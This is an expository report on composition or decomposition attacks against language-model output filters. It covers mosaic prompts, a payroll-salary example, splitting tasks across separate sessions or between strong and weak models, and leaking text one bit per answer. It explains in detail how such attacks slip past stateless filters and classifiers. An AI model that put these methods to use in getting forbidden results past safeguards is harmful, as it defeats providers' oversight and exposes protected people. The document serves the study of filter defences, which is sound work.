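# Composition attacks on output filters: how permitted answers add up to a forbidden one

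## Output filters and the attack by combination

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict which words come next, then trained further to answer requests. Most people use one by sending requests to a provider, which runs the model on computers it controls and returns the answers. The provider can therefore inspect these requests and answers and withhold some of them. An *output filter* checks each answer before it reaches the user. It passes answers that the provider's rules allow and replaces the others, typically with a refusal.

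In a *composition attack*, the attacker collects several answers that such a filter allows and combines them outside the filter into a result that the provider would have refused to supply. *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) calls the technique a "mosaic prompt". *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and several other recent papers call it a "decomposition attack". A jailbreak, by contrast, is an input that makes a model give an answer that is itself forbidden.

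### Where the checks sit

A provider can start by training the model to decline certain requests. Glukhov and colleagues describe this as the model censoring itself, as distinct from checks by a mechanism outside the model. They consider trained refusals unreliable because attackers had repeatedly found inputs that drew out the unwanted answers anyway, so they ask what an external mechanism could achieve instead.

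An external classifier, often a second language model, can check the request (the input) before the main model answers it, or the answer (the output) before the user sees it. Sun and colleagues give a practical reason for checking the request. Users notice the delay before the first word of an answer, and a check on the request can run while the main model is still processing it. A check on the answer can't start until there is text. The provider must then either hold the text back until the check finishes or show it as it is generated, in which case the user may already have read text that is later blocked.

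A filter can also read the question and answer together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes replacing two classifiers, one on the input and one on the output alone, with a single "exchange classifier" that reads each stretch of output in the context of the conversation. The change was meant to deal with coded language, metaphors and substitutions, which can make an answer look harmless to anyone who has not seen the question. For example, the answer "62" reveals nothing to a reader who doesn't know that the question was how many thousands a certain colleague earns.

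### What a filter guarantees

Glukhov and colleagues define the filter in a way that leaves open how anyone builds it. Let Σ be the alphabet of tokens, the words and pieces of words from which a model assembles text, and let Σ\* be the set of all strings that one can form from them. The provider's rules pick out a subset P of Σ\*, the *permissible set*, which contains the strings that the filter may release. The filter is then a function f:

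f(x) = x, if x is in P
f(x) = x′, otherwise, where x′ is also in P

The substitute x′ might be the sentence "I am unable to answer". Because x′ is also in P, the filter's output is always in P, whatever string the model produces. The same definition covers a check on requests, for which the provider may choose a different P. For example, a provider might permit the question "What does Ana earn?", which discloses nothing by itself, but forbid its true answer.

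This is an idealisation, since a real filter produces both false positives and false negatives, and many published attacks work by finding these errors. The composition attack is of more theoretical interest because it works even if f computes P without error.

The rules that fix P are either *semantic*, concerning what a text means, or *syntactic*, concerning which patterns it contains. Suppose a provider wants to keep salaries private. The syntactic rule "no answer may contain a person's name next to a number" is quick to check and unambiguous, but it blocks "Ana has 3 meetings today" and allows "Ana earns sixty-two thousand". The semantic rule "no answer may disclose what a person earns" handles both correctly, but applying it requires interpreting the text, a job providers mostly give to another language model. Glukhov and colleagues argue separately that no general procedure can apply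 semantic rules reliably. Their argument about composition does not depend on that claim, and they direct it at syntactic rules as well.

Rules of either kind also leave open how much text the filter checks. A *stateless* filter judges only the current request or answer, while a *stateful* monitor judges it together with earlier ones. According to Sun and colleagues, most language model services use stateless defences. *TwinGate* (2026), which proposes a stateful defence, similarly describes stateless defences as judging each prompt with no record of earlier ones.

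Filters differ in how much state they keep, though. An exchange classifier that reads a whole conversation is stateful within that conversation, but it has no access to one that the same user opened an hour earlier in another window. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) identifies this as the limit of standard monitors, which treat each conversation in isolation, and argues for monitors that reason across separate user contexts.

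### Ana's salary

Suppose a company lets its staff ask a language model assistant about the payroll. Managers need figures for their budgets, so the assistant may give the total pay of any group, but not any individual's salary. P therefore contains "The five people in the design team earn 300,000 together" but not "Ana earns 62,000". Assume that the filter applies this rule perfectly.

An employee who asks outright what Ana earns gets a refusal. He then asks what the five members of the design team earn together, and the assistant answers 300,000. In a new conversation he lists the other four members by name, without mentioning Ana, and asks for their total. The assistant answers 238,000. He subtracts:

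300,000 − 238,000 = 62,000

Ana's salary appears in neither answer. The filter has made no mistake, and nobody has tricked the model into breaking a rule.

Each total is a *part*, a permissible answer that the attacker collects. The *structure* is the rule for combining the parts, here subtracting the total for four from the total for five. (Glukhov and colleagues write the arrangement as a formula, with the letter S for the structure.) The employee, not the assistant, supplies the structure and the background knowledge that makes the subtraction valid. He has to know who belongs to the team, and that both totals cover the same period and the same kinds of pay. If the larger total included a bonus that the smaller one left out, he would get a wrong figure and might not notice.

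Someone who knows that five people earn 300,000 in total can infer only that Ana, one of the five, earns at most that much. The total for the other four, on its own, puts no limit on her salary. Subtracting the second total from the first gives her exact salary. *Compositional leakage* is the information that a set of answers reveals together beyond what each answer reveals separately.

He doesn't have to collect both totals himself. A friend in another department can request one from her own account and tell him the result. *Pooling* means combining answers received through different conversations, accounts or services, out of the provider's sight, and in this example he can do it by hand. Sun and colleagues base their analysis on the resulting gap between what a service can observe and what matters for security. The service can observe that certain requests seem to come from one user, but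 security depends on which answers the same person or group ends up holding. These groupings can differ in either direction, because one attacker may hold several accounts and several unconnected people may look like a single user.

A manager planning for the months when Ana will be on leave needs the total for four, and may ask for it in the same words as the attacker. Sun and colleagues treat this ambiguity as the basis of the attack. Blocking the request may harm an ordinary user, and allowing it may give the attacker a piece he needs. A better classifier for single requests would not help, because the request is the same in both cases. A stateful monitor would be better placed to stop the attack. If it detected that one person was requesting both totals, it could do the subtraction too and withhold whichever total he asked for last.

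### The argument in the literature

Glukhov and his co-authors, of the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and the University of Oxford, first circulated their argument as a preprint in 2023. Providers were treating the control of outputs as a machine learning task, to be solved with a better detector. They proposed treating it instead as a computer security problem, by asking what a determined adversary could do and which guarantees would still hold. The revised paper appeared under a new title, *Position: Fundamental Limitations of LLM Censorship Necessitate New Approaches*, in the 2024 proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. Its abstract adds a proposal missing from the preprint's abstract: syntactic rules strict enough to provide guarantees.

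The 2024 version made two relevant additions to the passage on mosaic prompts, which otherwise changed little. It states that an attacker can spread the requests over separate conversations, separate user accounts or other publicly available models, which this report calls pooling. It also acknowledges that the authors had concentrated on worst cases.

Researchers were already splitting problems into pieces when Glukhov and colleagues wrote their 2023 paper, which does not present the idea as new. Some broke hard questions into subquestions to get better answers, and one group put the subquestions to a model in separate contexts, which made its stated reasoning more faithful. Others had split up a forbidden task to produce phishing material, but did not discuss this as a general problem for filters. Glukhov and colleagues connected these practices and stated what they imply for any mechanism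 that passes or blocks one string at a time.

In a footnote in both versions of their paper, Glukhov and colleagues credit Isaac Asimov with a very similar attack on his Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, reads Asimov's stories as an extended thought experiment about whether a set of rules can reliably control partly autonomous machines, which makes them a less surprising source. The chapter cited in the footnote comes from *The Naked Sun*, a novel first serialised in 1956, in which someone poisons an official on a planet where robots do all the work. The detective, Elijah Baley, points out that a clever criminal could divide such a deed among several robots so that none of them would recognise its own share as harmful. He concludes that people have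 misstated the First Law, and that it should forbid a robot to do anything that *to its knowledge* will harm a human being.

Baley's correction carries over to the filter fairly well. The filter also applies its rule only to the fragment in front of it, and the person who divided the task keeps the plan to himself. But in the novel a robot takes the last step by handing over the poisoned drink, whereas the payroll assistant only gives out totals and the employee has to do the rest.

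Glukhov and colleagues conclude that any filter of the kind defined above can ensure that each string it releases lies in P. It cannot guarantee anything about what the released strings yield in combination, because it has no access to the other parts or to the structure. They call defence against the attack "in most cases futile".

The limit on the guarantee is hard to dispute, since the payroll filter worked perfectly and the salary was still revealed. Calling output filters "futile" is a stronger claim, and the definition of f does not establish it. Whether it is true depends on how often attackers know the structure, whether they can get the parts, how much of the traffic a monitor can see, and what a provider would lose by refusing more requests. The paper concedes that the attack may not always be viable.

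Given this argument, it is also unclear whether safety can be a property of a single output. The company's rule about salaries could mean that no answer may state an individual's salary, or that nobody may learn an individual's salary by using the assistant. A filter can enforce the first version by checking each answer. But inspecting the sentence "These four people earn 238,000 together" can't determine whether somebody will learn Ana's salary, because that depends on what other information the person has.

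A provider could try to make the two readings coincide by shrinking P until no combination of its members revealed forbidden information. Glukhov and colleagues consider a service so restricted that it works like a large lookup table. The provider would check every possible combination of exchanges, up to some bound, in advance. Glukhov and colleagues expect the number of combinations to make this impractical. Making P small also does not by itself prevent leaks. If the assistant gave out only the company's total monthly pay, and one person resigned while nothing else changed, the totals before and after would differ by that person's salary.

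## What the attacker must already know

The employee who worked out Ana's salary supplied the structure and the background knowledge himself. How serious a composition attack is depends largely on how much of this the attacker must supply, and on how much he would still lack without the model.

### Parts and structure

The usual formula for the attack comes from the philosophy of language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) states the *principle of compositionality*, which holds that what a complex expression means depends only on its structure and on what its constituents (the smaller expressions in it) mean. Structure matters because the same words can combine in different ways. Someone can know every word in "big dogs and cats" and still not know whether the cats are big, because "big" can attach to "dogs" or to "dogs and cats".

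Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, the preprint version of their argument, applied the principle to forbidden text:

w = S({e₁, e₂, ..., eₙ})

Here w is an impermissible string, e₁ to eₙ are the permissible parts, and S is the structure. The curly brackets denote a set, which records neither order nor repetition, so S must specify where each part goes and how many times it occurs.

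The formula is looser than the principle behind it. The logician Richard Montague stated the principle as an equation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces:

m(F(e₁, ..., eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), ..., m(eₖ))

F is a grammatical rule that builds an expression from parts, m assigns each expression its meaning, and G calculates the meaning of the whole from the meanings of the parts. Montague has one operation on expressions and another on meanings, while the attack formula has a single operation on strings. The payroll attack fits neither very well. The two totals are not parts of the sentence "Ana earns 62,000", which the employee inferred from what the totals mean. S therefore has to cover calculation and inference as well as arrangement.

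S also has to include background facts. Szabó (2008) points out in *The Case for Compositionality* that philosophers always read the principle of compositionality with a tacit "that's all" clause, so the meaning of the whole depends only on the parts and how they are combined. The formula for the attack likewise has only two inputs. If the subtraction works only because both totals cover the same month, the employee's knowledge of that fact has to count as part of S.

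An attacker needs a rule for combining the parts he has collected, not one that works for all of English. The attack can therefore work even if compositionality fails for natural languages. Some philosophers think it does fail, because the meaning of a sentence sometimes seems to depend on the speaker's intentions or the setting. Szabó notes that the principle holds for most formal languages, so the dispute hardly arises when the parts are pieces of a computer program.

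### Permissible sets that are not closed

A set is *closed* under an operation if applying the operation to members of the set always gives another member. The even numbers are closed under addition, while the odd numbers are not, since 3 + 5 = 8. A composition attack requires a permissible set P that is not closed under S, which means that there are parts for which

e₁, ..., eₙ are all in P, but S({e₁, ..., eₙ}) is not in P.

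Closure depends on both the set and the operation. P is closed under adding the pay totals of separate teams, because the result is the total for a larger group, which the payroll assistant was already allowed to state. P is not closed under subtracting one total from another, because the result may be an individual's salary.

Permissible sets are very often not closed. Glukhov and colleagues argue that a useful model must be allowed to output the smallest units of text, such as letters. If P contained every letter and were closed under joining strings end to end, it would contain every possible text. So if a provider permits every letter and forbids at least one text, its permissible set is not closed.

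Two papers prove comparable results for AI systems assembled from several components. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes a system by its capabilities and by rules that produce new capabilities from old ones. A set of capabilities is safe if applying the rules repeatedly never produces a forbidden capability. In the paper's example, the capability f is forbidden, and the only rule produces f when u₁ and u₂ are both present. The sets {u₁} and {u₂} are each safe, but their union is not. This couldn't happen if every rule needed only one capability, because every capability the union could produce would come from one of the two sets alone.

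Spera acknowledges that the mathematical observation is old and that security researchers have for decades studied how privileges combine. He found that 42.6 per cent of 900 recorded runs, taken from two public collections of ordinary multi-tool tasks, contained a step that needed several capabilities jointly. Those tasks were not attacks, so the figure is weak evidence of how often permitted parts yield something forbidden. Spera also has a commercial interest in the method, for which he cites a provisional patent.

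Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that for every program q there are two programs c and d, neither equivalent to q, such that running d and then running c on its output does exactly what q does. Their d doubles its input and adds an odd number, say 1. Their c subtracts the 1, halves the result and then does what q would have done. Given the input 5, d produces 11, and c turns 11 back into 5 and proceeds as q. To ensure that c is not equivalent to q, they make it behave differently from q on the input 0, which d never produces.

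A test that blocks only programs equivalent to q would pass both c and d. But d does only some simple arithmetic, so anyone who has c practically has q. The proof shows that every program can be split, which is a much weaker claim than that every program has a split that would help an attacker.

### Knowing the language

To use the formula, an attacker has to know, loosely speaking, the language in which the parts combine. This knowledge has several components, which are easier to tell apart in a programming example than in the payroll totals. Suppose a company forbids its assistant to write a program that lists staff in order of pay, but allows it to write general-purpose functions. An employee collects a function that reads a table from a file, one that sorts a table by a chosen column, and one that prints a column of names.

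The attacker must know the rules for combining the answers, in this case the syntax of the programming language, so that he can pass the result of each function to the next. If he gets the syntax wrong, the program usually fails to run and he notices at once.

Subject knowledge is harder to check. The attacker has to know which column holds the pay, and whether the figures for part-time staff show their actual pay or its full-time equivalent. If he makes a mistake here, his list will look fine but rank people wrongly.

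Finally, the attacker needs a plan. He must see that reading, sorting and printing are enough, and that he has to sort the table before he drops the pay column. He needs most of the plan before he has any of the parts, because he uses it to decide what to ask for. Glukhov and colleagues add that, besides the structure, he must know which permissible requests will produce the parts. For example, he might get a refusal if he asks for "a function to sort staff by salary" but not if he asks for "a function to sort a table by a column".

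### Who supplies the structure

The attacker may know all this from his own work or education, as the employee did with the payroll totals, or he may get it elsewhere.

Glukhov and colleagues suggested in a 2023 figure caption that a user might obtain the structure from the model itself. The corresponding caption in the 2024 version no longer mentions this. The idea is plausible enough, since a user can ask in one conversation how a task divides into steps and ask for the steps in others. But the plan is then another answer that has to pass the filter, and it may be the easiest one to recognise. None of the three functions mentions salaries, whereas a plan for combining them to rank staff by pay probably does. The user must also be able to follow the plan. If e₁ contains the instructions, S shrinks to following them with the rest, which still takes some competence.

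A weaker model could also do the planning. An attacker can run a small model on his own computer, where the provider's filter doesn't apply, and use it to divide the task, then send the stronger, filtered model only the pieces the small one can't manage. This helps only if the task is easier to divide than to do. The pay ranking divides into obvious steps, but finding the right intermediate results may be most of the work of proving a difficult theorem, and a model that could find them might not need much help with the rest.

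A tool that receives the answers may even combine them without anyone planning it. If the payroll assistant writes each total into a spreadsheet that already has a column for differences, the spreadsheet does the subtraction. The two versions of the argument by Glukhov and colleagues conflict on whether tools can do this. The 2023 text says that a tool such as an email interface, unlike a user, "may be able" to compose permissible outputs into impermissible behaviour, and the 2024 text says that it "may not be able" to. Each statement is true of some tools. A spreadsheet or a program that stores its results can combine many answers, but an email interface can't combine any if it carries out one instruction at a time and keeps no record.

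Spera's model describes the second kind of tool. His rules apply as soon as the required capabilities are present, so nobody has to know the structure or put effort into using it. That is reasonable for software components that someone has already connected, but less reasonable for a person with three answers from a chatbot, who may not know how to combine them.

### The alphabet objection

A model that recites the alphabet does not give away every secret that could be written down, even though every text consists of permitted letters. As Glukhov and colleagues themselves point out, a user who can put the letters in the right order must already know the text, so the letters tell him nothing new.

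The same holds for digits. Suppose the employee knows only that Ana's salary is a five-digit number, and gets the assistant to list the digits from 0 to 9. He can write down 62,000, but he can just as easily write down any of the other 89,999 five-digit numbers, and he could do that before he asked. If he asks only for 0, 2 and 6, the choice of digits does carry information about the salary, but he already had that information.

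This objection limits the general argument for the attack. Glukhov and colleagues argue that any forbidden string divides into permissible parts because it divides into units such as letters. That is correct, but it guarantees only a division into units that give the attacker no information. The principle of compositionality doesn't guarantee a division into larger parts that are both permissible and informative, because it "does not dictate what the parts are", in the words of the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Compositionality*. The attacker has to find such a division for the particular text, as the employee did when he thought of the two totals.

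The objection applies only where the user chooses the letters or digits. If the employee asks for the second digit of Ana's salary and the assistant replies "2", he learns something, because the assistant took that digit from her salary. The same "2" would tell him nothing about her salary if the assistant were counting to ten. A filter that permits every single digit, whatever the question, would let him collect all five digits.

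### Dividing the information

Information theory makes this division of labour more exact. One *bit* is the information needed to halve a number of equally likely possibilities. Let w be the forbidden result, K everything that the attacker knows beforehand, including as much of the structure as he has, and E the parts he collects. Then

H(w | K) = I(w; E | K) + H(w | K, E)

The left side is the attacker's uncertainty about w before he asks for anything. The first term on the right is how much the parts reduce that uncertainty, and the last term is the uncertainty that remains.

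If a user doesn't know Ana's salary, reciting the digits leaves all of his uncertainty in the last term, about 16.5 bits for 90,000 equally likely salaries. If he can put the digits in order because he knows the salary, all three terms are zero, and the forbidden result he ends up with is one he already had. The attack matters when the left side is large, meaning the attacker lacks information, and the last term is small, meaning the parts supply it. He can make the last term small only if he knows the structure or can obtain it with little effort.

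In an intermediate case, the assistant agrees to list the digits of Ana's salary in ascending order and answers 0, 0, 0, 2, 6. An outsider who knows only that the salary has five digits goes from 90,000 candidates to eight, such as 20,600 and 62,000. He gains about 13.5 bits and needs 3 more to identify the salary. A colleague who knows that the company pays in round thousands starts with 90 candidates and is left with 26,000 and 62,000. If she also knows that nobody in Ana's grade earns less than 40,000, she starts with 60 candidates and ends with one. Only she learns the salary, although the answer gives her less than 6 bits, under half of what it gives the outsider.

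Franco and Gershenson apply similar reasoning to an attacker who looks for inputs that make an AI agent act dangerously. Suppose inputs are generated by running programs whose bits are chosen by coin flips. If these inputs lead to a dangerous action with probability at most ε, then a procedure that consistently finds dangerous inputs must already contain about log₂(1/ε) bits of information about where the agent misbehaves. If ε is one in a million, that is about 20 bits. They offer this as a point for discussion without proving it, and the exact probability is not computable.

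Twenty bits of information fit into three ordinary characters of text, but finding the right three by trial might take a million attempts. Similarly, the way a composition attack divides a task may be hard to discover but take only one sentence to explain, so the first attacker may need expertise that later attackers don't.

### Secret sharing

The parts in the alphabet case contain no information about the result, whereas in secret sharing they together contain all of it, though no single part contains any. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) introduced this method, now a standard tool of cryptography, for protecting keys. George Blakley published a different scheme the same year. Shamir began with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would have to carry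 252 keys.

Shamir's solution divides a secret number into n pieces so that any k of them make the secret easy to calculate, while k − 1 or fewer leave every possible value equally likely. For k = 2, the secret is the height at which a randomly chosen straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each piece is another point on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the secret. Someone with only one point can draw a line from it to any height on the axis, so he learns nothing about the secret. Shamir uses arithmetic modulo a prime number, which makes the possible values exactly equally likely. For larger k, he replaces the line with a curve that k points determine.

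With two pieces that are both necessary, there is an even simpler method, the *one-time pad*. Take the secret 1011 and choose a first share at random, say 0110. Compare the two digit by digit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, an operation with the symbol ⊕:

1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101

The result, 1101, is the second share. The same operation on the two shares returns the secret:

0110 ⊕ 1101 = 1011

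The first share is random, so it reveals nothing about the secret. The second share, 1101, also reveals nothing on its own. For each of the sixteen possible secrets, exactly one first share would have produced 1101. For example, that first share is 0110 if the secret is 1011, and 1101 if the secret is 0000. All sixteen first shares were equally likely, so 1101 was equally likely whatever the secret was. In terms of the equation above, each share alone supplies 0 bits, and the two together supply all 4.

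A test that examines one share at a time can therefore block more of the forbidden shares only by blocking more of the harmless ones in the same proportion. Suppose a test blocks four of the sixteen possible strings. It then blocks a given share with a probability of one in four, whether the secret is the forbidden 1011 or a harmless 0000. More computing power would not improve the test, and neither would programming it with the forbidden secret.

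The example shows what is possible, but it isn't typical of a language model's answers. Someone who knows the secret has to prepare the shares, using random digits to remove every trace of it. A user who asks a model for pay totals or sorting functions gets answers about a recognisable subject, which often reveal something on their own. The structure is also unusually easy to learn here, because anyone can master the ⊕ operation in a minute.

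### Between the two extremes

Most real cases fall between the alphabet and the one-time pad. LIMSWiki's *Secret sharing* contrasts secure sharing, which is "all or nothing", with insecure sharing, in which each additional share gives the attacker more information. The payroll totals are closer to insecure sharing, since the team's total already limits what Ana can earn. But like Shamir's pieces, they have to match. Shamir recommends replacing all the pieces from time to time, because an attacker can't combine pieces from different editions. Payroll totals from different months may fail to combine for much the same reason.

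The three functions for the pay ranking are closer to the alphabet, because a competent programmer could write them himself and none of them contains any information about the staff. The assistant mostly saves him time, which the equation doesn't count because it treats anything the attacker could work out as already known. The same functions might give a less competent programmer real knowledge, but he is also less likely to be able to join them.

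Glukhov and colleagues conceded in 2023 that the attack "can require strong assumptions on malicious users" and that the practical risk must be assessed case by case. They repeated the concession in 2024, but pointed out that others had already produced phishing material this way. So the assumptions sometimes hold, and an attacker who already knows how the pieces fit together may want the model mainly to produce them.

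## Why a filter that judges one output at a time misses the combination

An attacker who knows the structure still has to get the parts past the filter. The argument that he can do so has four premises:

1. The filter decides about each output from that output alone.
2. Some set of answers yields the forbidden result when combined, and each of them is permissible because innocent users need it too.
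3. The attacker can request these answers in separate contexts.
4. He can combine them where the filter does not operate.

The filter can therefore pass every answer while the attacker still obtains the forbidden result. The argument needs the clause about innocent users because the provider could otherwise remove one of the answers from P.

### What the filter has to go on

Real filters often use more than the output. An exchange classifier also reads the conversation, and the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* adds *probes*, small classifiers that read the model's internal numerical states while it writes. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that they left out methods based on internal states and "global" methods that combine several sources of information.

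A probe of the model's internal states might detect something that the text doesn't show, but those states depend only on the current conversation. If an attacker and an innocent user each open a new conversation and send the same request, a filter that uses the probe will block both equally often. The argument therefore also applies to a filter that judges the whole current conversation, as long as the attacker requests each part in a separate conversation. It doesn't apply to a monitor that remembers other conversations.

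### Results with an impermissible core

Some forbidden results may have an essential part that is forbidden on its own. Suppose a company's assistant isn't allowed to mock a named colleague, and an employee wants a mocking poem for Ben's leaving party. Permitted answers can supply the rhymes and the facts about Ben's career, but not the mockery. However the employee divides the task, one piece will contain the mockery, unless the pieces are so small, like single letters, that they tell him nothing.

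The best reply to this comes from *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), which argues that many malicious tasks combine a hard but benign part with an easy but malicious one. The attacker can get the hard part from a strong model that refuses malicious requests, and do the easy part with a weaker model that doesn't refuse. For example, the employee has the assistant write a fluent, affectionate poem about Ben, then has a weaker model change a few lines to mock him, so the filter never receives the mocking version.

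On this account, only the parts that the attacker needs from the filtered model have to be permissible. This approach fails when the malicious part is also the hard one, and Jones and colleagues claim only that it works for many malicious tasks, not all. They also point out that an attacker gains nothing by combining models if he could produce the result himself. Better weak models can therefore handle harder malicious parts, but they also reduce how much the attacker needs the filtered model.

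Researchers who study composition attacks select tasks that divide well, so it is hard to say how many forbidden tasks have a core that is both impermissible and difficult. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) built their test tasks from scratch because they feared that tasks in existing collections might not divide cleanly, and that the pieces might still expose the purpose or need unnatural changes.

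Sun and colleagues accepted a task only if the service refused it as a whole, the attacker's own model could not do it alone, and that model could divide it into requests that a stateless filter should allow. They screened 491 synthetic programming tasks and kept 262. The attacker's model produced a well-formed plan for all 491, but in the other 229 cases the returned pieces, or the program assembled from them, did not work. They had specified every task from the start as two to six separate outputs, so the 53 per cent success rate is not an estimate for forbidden tasks in general.

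### Wording that betrays the purpose

A part can be harmless even when the request for it reveals the attacker's intent. Kothamasu and colleagues encountered this when they made abstract steps concrete. Each step was neutral until they filled in the names of particular files and tables and the values to enter. In the payroll case, the neutral step "add a row to a table" became "add a pay rise for me to the payroll table", which reveals the intent.

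They therefore had a language model divide the tasks in a way that avoided such giveaways. Then they showed each piece, without the rest of its task, to three guard models, which are language models trained to label unsafe text. The guard models labelled between 96.5 and 97.3 per cent of the pieces harmless. A task had six pieces on average. If each piece passes with a probability of 0.97, independently of the others, all six pass with a probability of

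0.97⁶ ≈ 0.83

A filter of this quality would interrupt about one attack in six. It would interrupt fewer if the suspicious pieces were concentrated in a few tasks. An attacker whose request fails can also reword it and try again.

Rewording works as long as there is an innocent way to ask for the same thing. Sun and colleagues took 1,152 attack requests and generated requests for the same functions in innocent settings, keeping those whose answers passed the same tests. They had at least ten innocent counterparts for 848 of the attack requests, so most of these parts could be requested for an innocent purpose. The counterparts did not come from real users, so we can't tell from them whether many people have such needs.

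A filter could also work from a catalogue of forbidden aims and check whether a request might serve one of them. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, trained a small model to match harmless-looking requests to the aims behind them. It did this better than much larger general-purpose models on aims held out for testing. Such a model would give the filter some of the knowledge of the structure that Glukhov and colleagues assume it lacks. But a match only shows what a request could be used for, so the manager's request for the total pay of Ana's four teammates would match just as the attacker's would.

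### Refusing the parts

The model may refuse a part that the filter would have passed. This helps the provider only if the model can tell the attacker from the manager, and it sees the same text as the filter. Sun and colleagues sent each request to the service only once, and for the 262 tasks they kept, the service returned every part in working order. An attacker who is refused a part can request it from another provider.

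The provider could also forbid parts outright. Blocking one part is enough to stop a task, so the provider can choose the part that the fewest innocent users want. Sun and colleagues calculated how many innocent requests this would block across 91 tasks with 365 parts. They used 11,393 *matched controls*, which are innocent requests for the same capability as one step of an attack. Blocking the chosen part of every task would refuse 1,998 of these requests, or 17.5 per cent, even if the provider recognised every part without error.

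The effect on the whole service depends on how common such requests are. If one innocent request in a thousand asks for a part of this kind, the provider would refuse about 0.018 per cent of all innocent requests, but all of those refusals would fall on people who do that type of work. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a similar but milder concentration for filters that the AI company Anthropic built to block information about weapons. The filters blocked 3.4 per cent of the chemistry-related queries that the model had not already refused. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the refusal rate across all traffic was 0.38 per cent, and that a newer system reduced it to 0.05 per cent.

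Forbidding a part also works only if the attacker has no other way to get the result. Sun and colleagues assume in their calculation that he must use the listed parts. But in the payroll case, if the company forbids totals for four people, he can ask for the total for six people, the design team plus one outsider, and then for the same group without Ana.

The provider could instead withhold answers at random, regardless of content. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) show in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* that to halve the guaranteed limit on what one answer leaks, the provider has to halve the share of answers it lets through, which also halves the benefit to innocent users.

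### Separate requests, combined out of sight

The parts often depend on one another. If the attacker has to quote one answer to ask for the next, the pieces come together in a single conversation, but he usually needs to carry over very little. For the pay ranking, he only has to say which column to sort by. The tasks of Kothamasu and colleagues consist of dependent steps, yet the model can carry out each one with no record of the earlier conversations. Revising a long report, for example, is different because the last request has to include nearly the whole text, which gives an exchange classifier a fair chance of recognising it.

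The attacker must also be able to combine the parts where the filter can't check the result. This is easy when he only has to subtract one total from another. It is less obvious for *agents*, language models that act through tools such as databases and messaging systems. The agent tasks of Kothamasu and colleagues use an average of 2.61 such services, and the effects of the separate steps combine inside them. The model's provider may have no access to these services, but whoever runs them can check what has changed. For example, a company's payroll database could reject any pay rise that a manager has not approved, whatever requests led to it. This would protect the company, but it would do so by checking the combined result, which the output filter does not do.

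### Two permitted answers are enough

According to Glukhov and colleagues, to guarantee that no forbidden text gets out, a filter could allow only one possible output.

A filter might allow only "Yes" and "No". Neither word discloses anything by itself, but if the user's question determines which word appears, each answer can distinguish between two possibilities and so carry one bit of information.

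The rest is counting. If a filter allows M distinguishable outputs, k answers can form Mᵏ different sequences. To single out one of N possibilities there must be at least N sequences, so

Mᵏ ≥ N, or k ≥ log₂ N / log₂ M

If a filter allows M different outputs, each answer carries at most log₂ M bits. If Ana's salary is one of 90 round thousands, six yes-or-no answers are too few, since 2⁶ = 64, but seven can be enough, since 2⁷ = 128. A text of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits a character, contains 8,000 bits. Revealing it takes 8,000 answers from a filter that allows two outputs, 800 from one that allows 1,024, and 400 from one that allows 1,048,576.

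Shortening the list of permitted outputs is therefore a weak defence. Cutting it from about a million to about a thousand only doubles the attacker's work. An answer carries zero bits only when M, the number of permitted outputs, is 1. Any filter that ever passes something other than a refusal has an M of at least 2, because the refusal also counts as an output.

These figures are upper limits on what the answers can carry. The answers reach them only if the model can work out the forbidden text and refer to the same version of it in thousands of separate conversations. That is easy for a salary stored in a database, but harder for a text the model composes itself, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

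Whether the text is readable also depends on how many of the yes-or-no answers are wrong. If 1 per cent are wrong, and the errors are scattered at random, about 77 of the 1,000 characters will be wrong and the text will probably still be readable. If 10 per cent are wrong, about 570 characters will be wrong and the text will be unreadable.

In 2023 Glukhov and colleagues thought that GPT-4 would struggle with the task, but that models "soon to come" might manage it. A test with a newer model suggests that such instructions can still reduce accuracy. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two attacks that scatter a request through a longer text and disguise the answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 per cent of a set of difficult science questions correctly without an attack, 49 per cent under one attack and 32.3 per cent under the other. Guessing would have scored about 25 per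 cent. Neither attack spelled out the answer one bit at a time, so the figures are only indirect evidence about that limiting case.

The model must also follow the instruction. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their attack relies on limited checks on requests. A filter that checks the question "Does Ana earn more than 50,000?" together with its answer can block the exchange. In Anthropic's tests, people trying to defeat the filters found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries when separate classifiers checked the request and the output, and 2 in 226,000 when an exchange classifier checked them together. The second rate is about half the first, although two cases are too few for a precise comparison.

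Finally, the user must be able to make as many requests as he likes. With a limit of 100 requests a day, collecting 8,000 answers would take 80 days, and a monitor that records past requests might detect the pattern long before then.

The limiting case rules out a guarantee based only on restricting outputs. It doesn't show that deployed services leak forbidden texts in this way, because they can also check requests, train the model to refuse and limit how often each user may ask.

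### A closed list of approved answers

Glukhov and colleagues offer one way around this problem, which is to restrict the requests as well as the outputs. The provider approves a set of *prompt templates* in advance, each a sentence with blanks. An email assistant might accept "Please schedule a meeting with [attendees] for [date]" and a few dozen similar requests. A classifier selects the approved template that best fits what the user wrote, and ordinary software can fill in the blanks. Users can no longer give the model their own instructions, so they can't make it spell out a text of their choice.

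He can still combine approved answers, however, as with the two payroll totals. The provider therefore has to check the answers in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly. For a list of 1,000 approved answers, it is as follows:

| Answers taken together | Sets to check | Time needed at 1,000 checks a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | 8 minutes |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | 2 days |
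| 4 | 41,417,124,750 | 1.3 years |
| 5 | 8,250,291,250,200 | 261 years |

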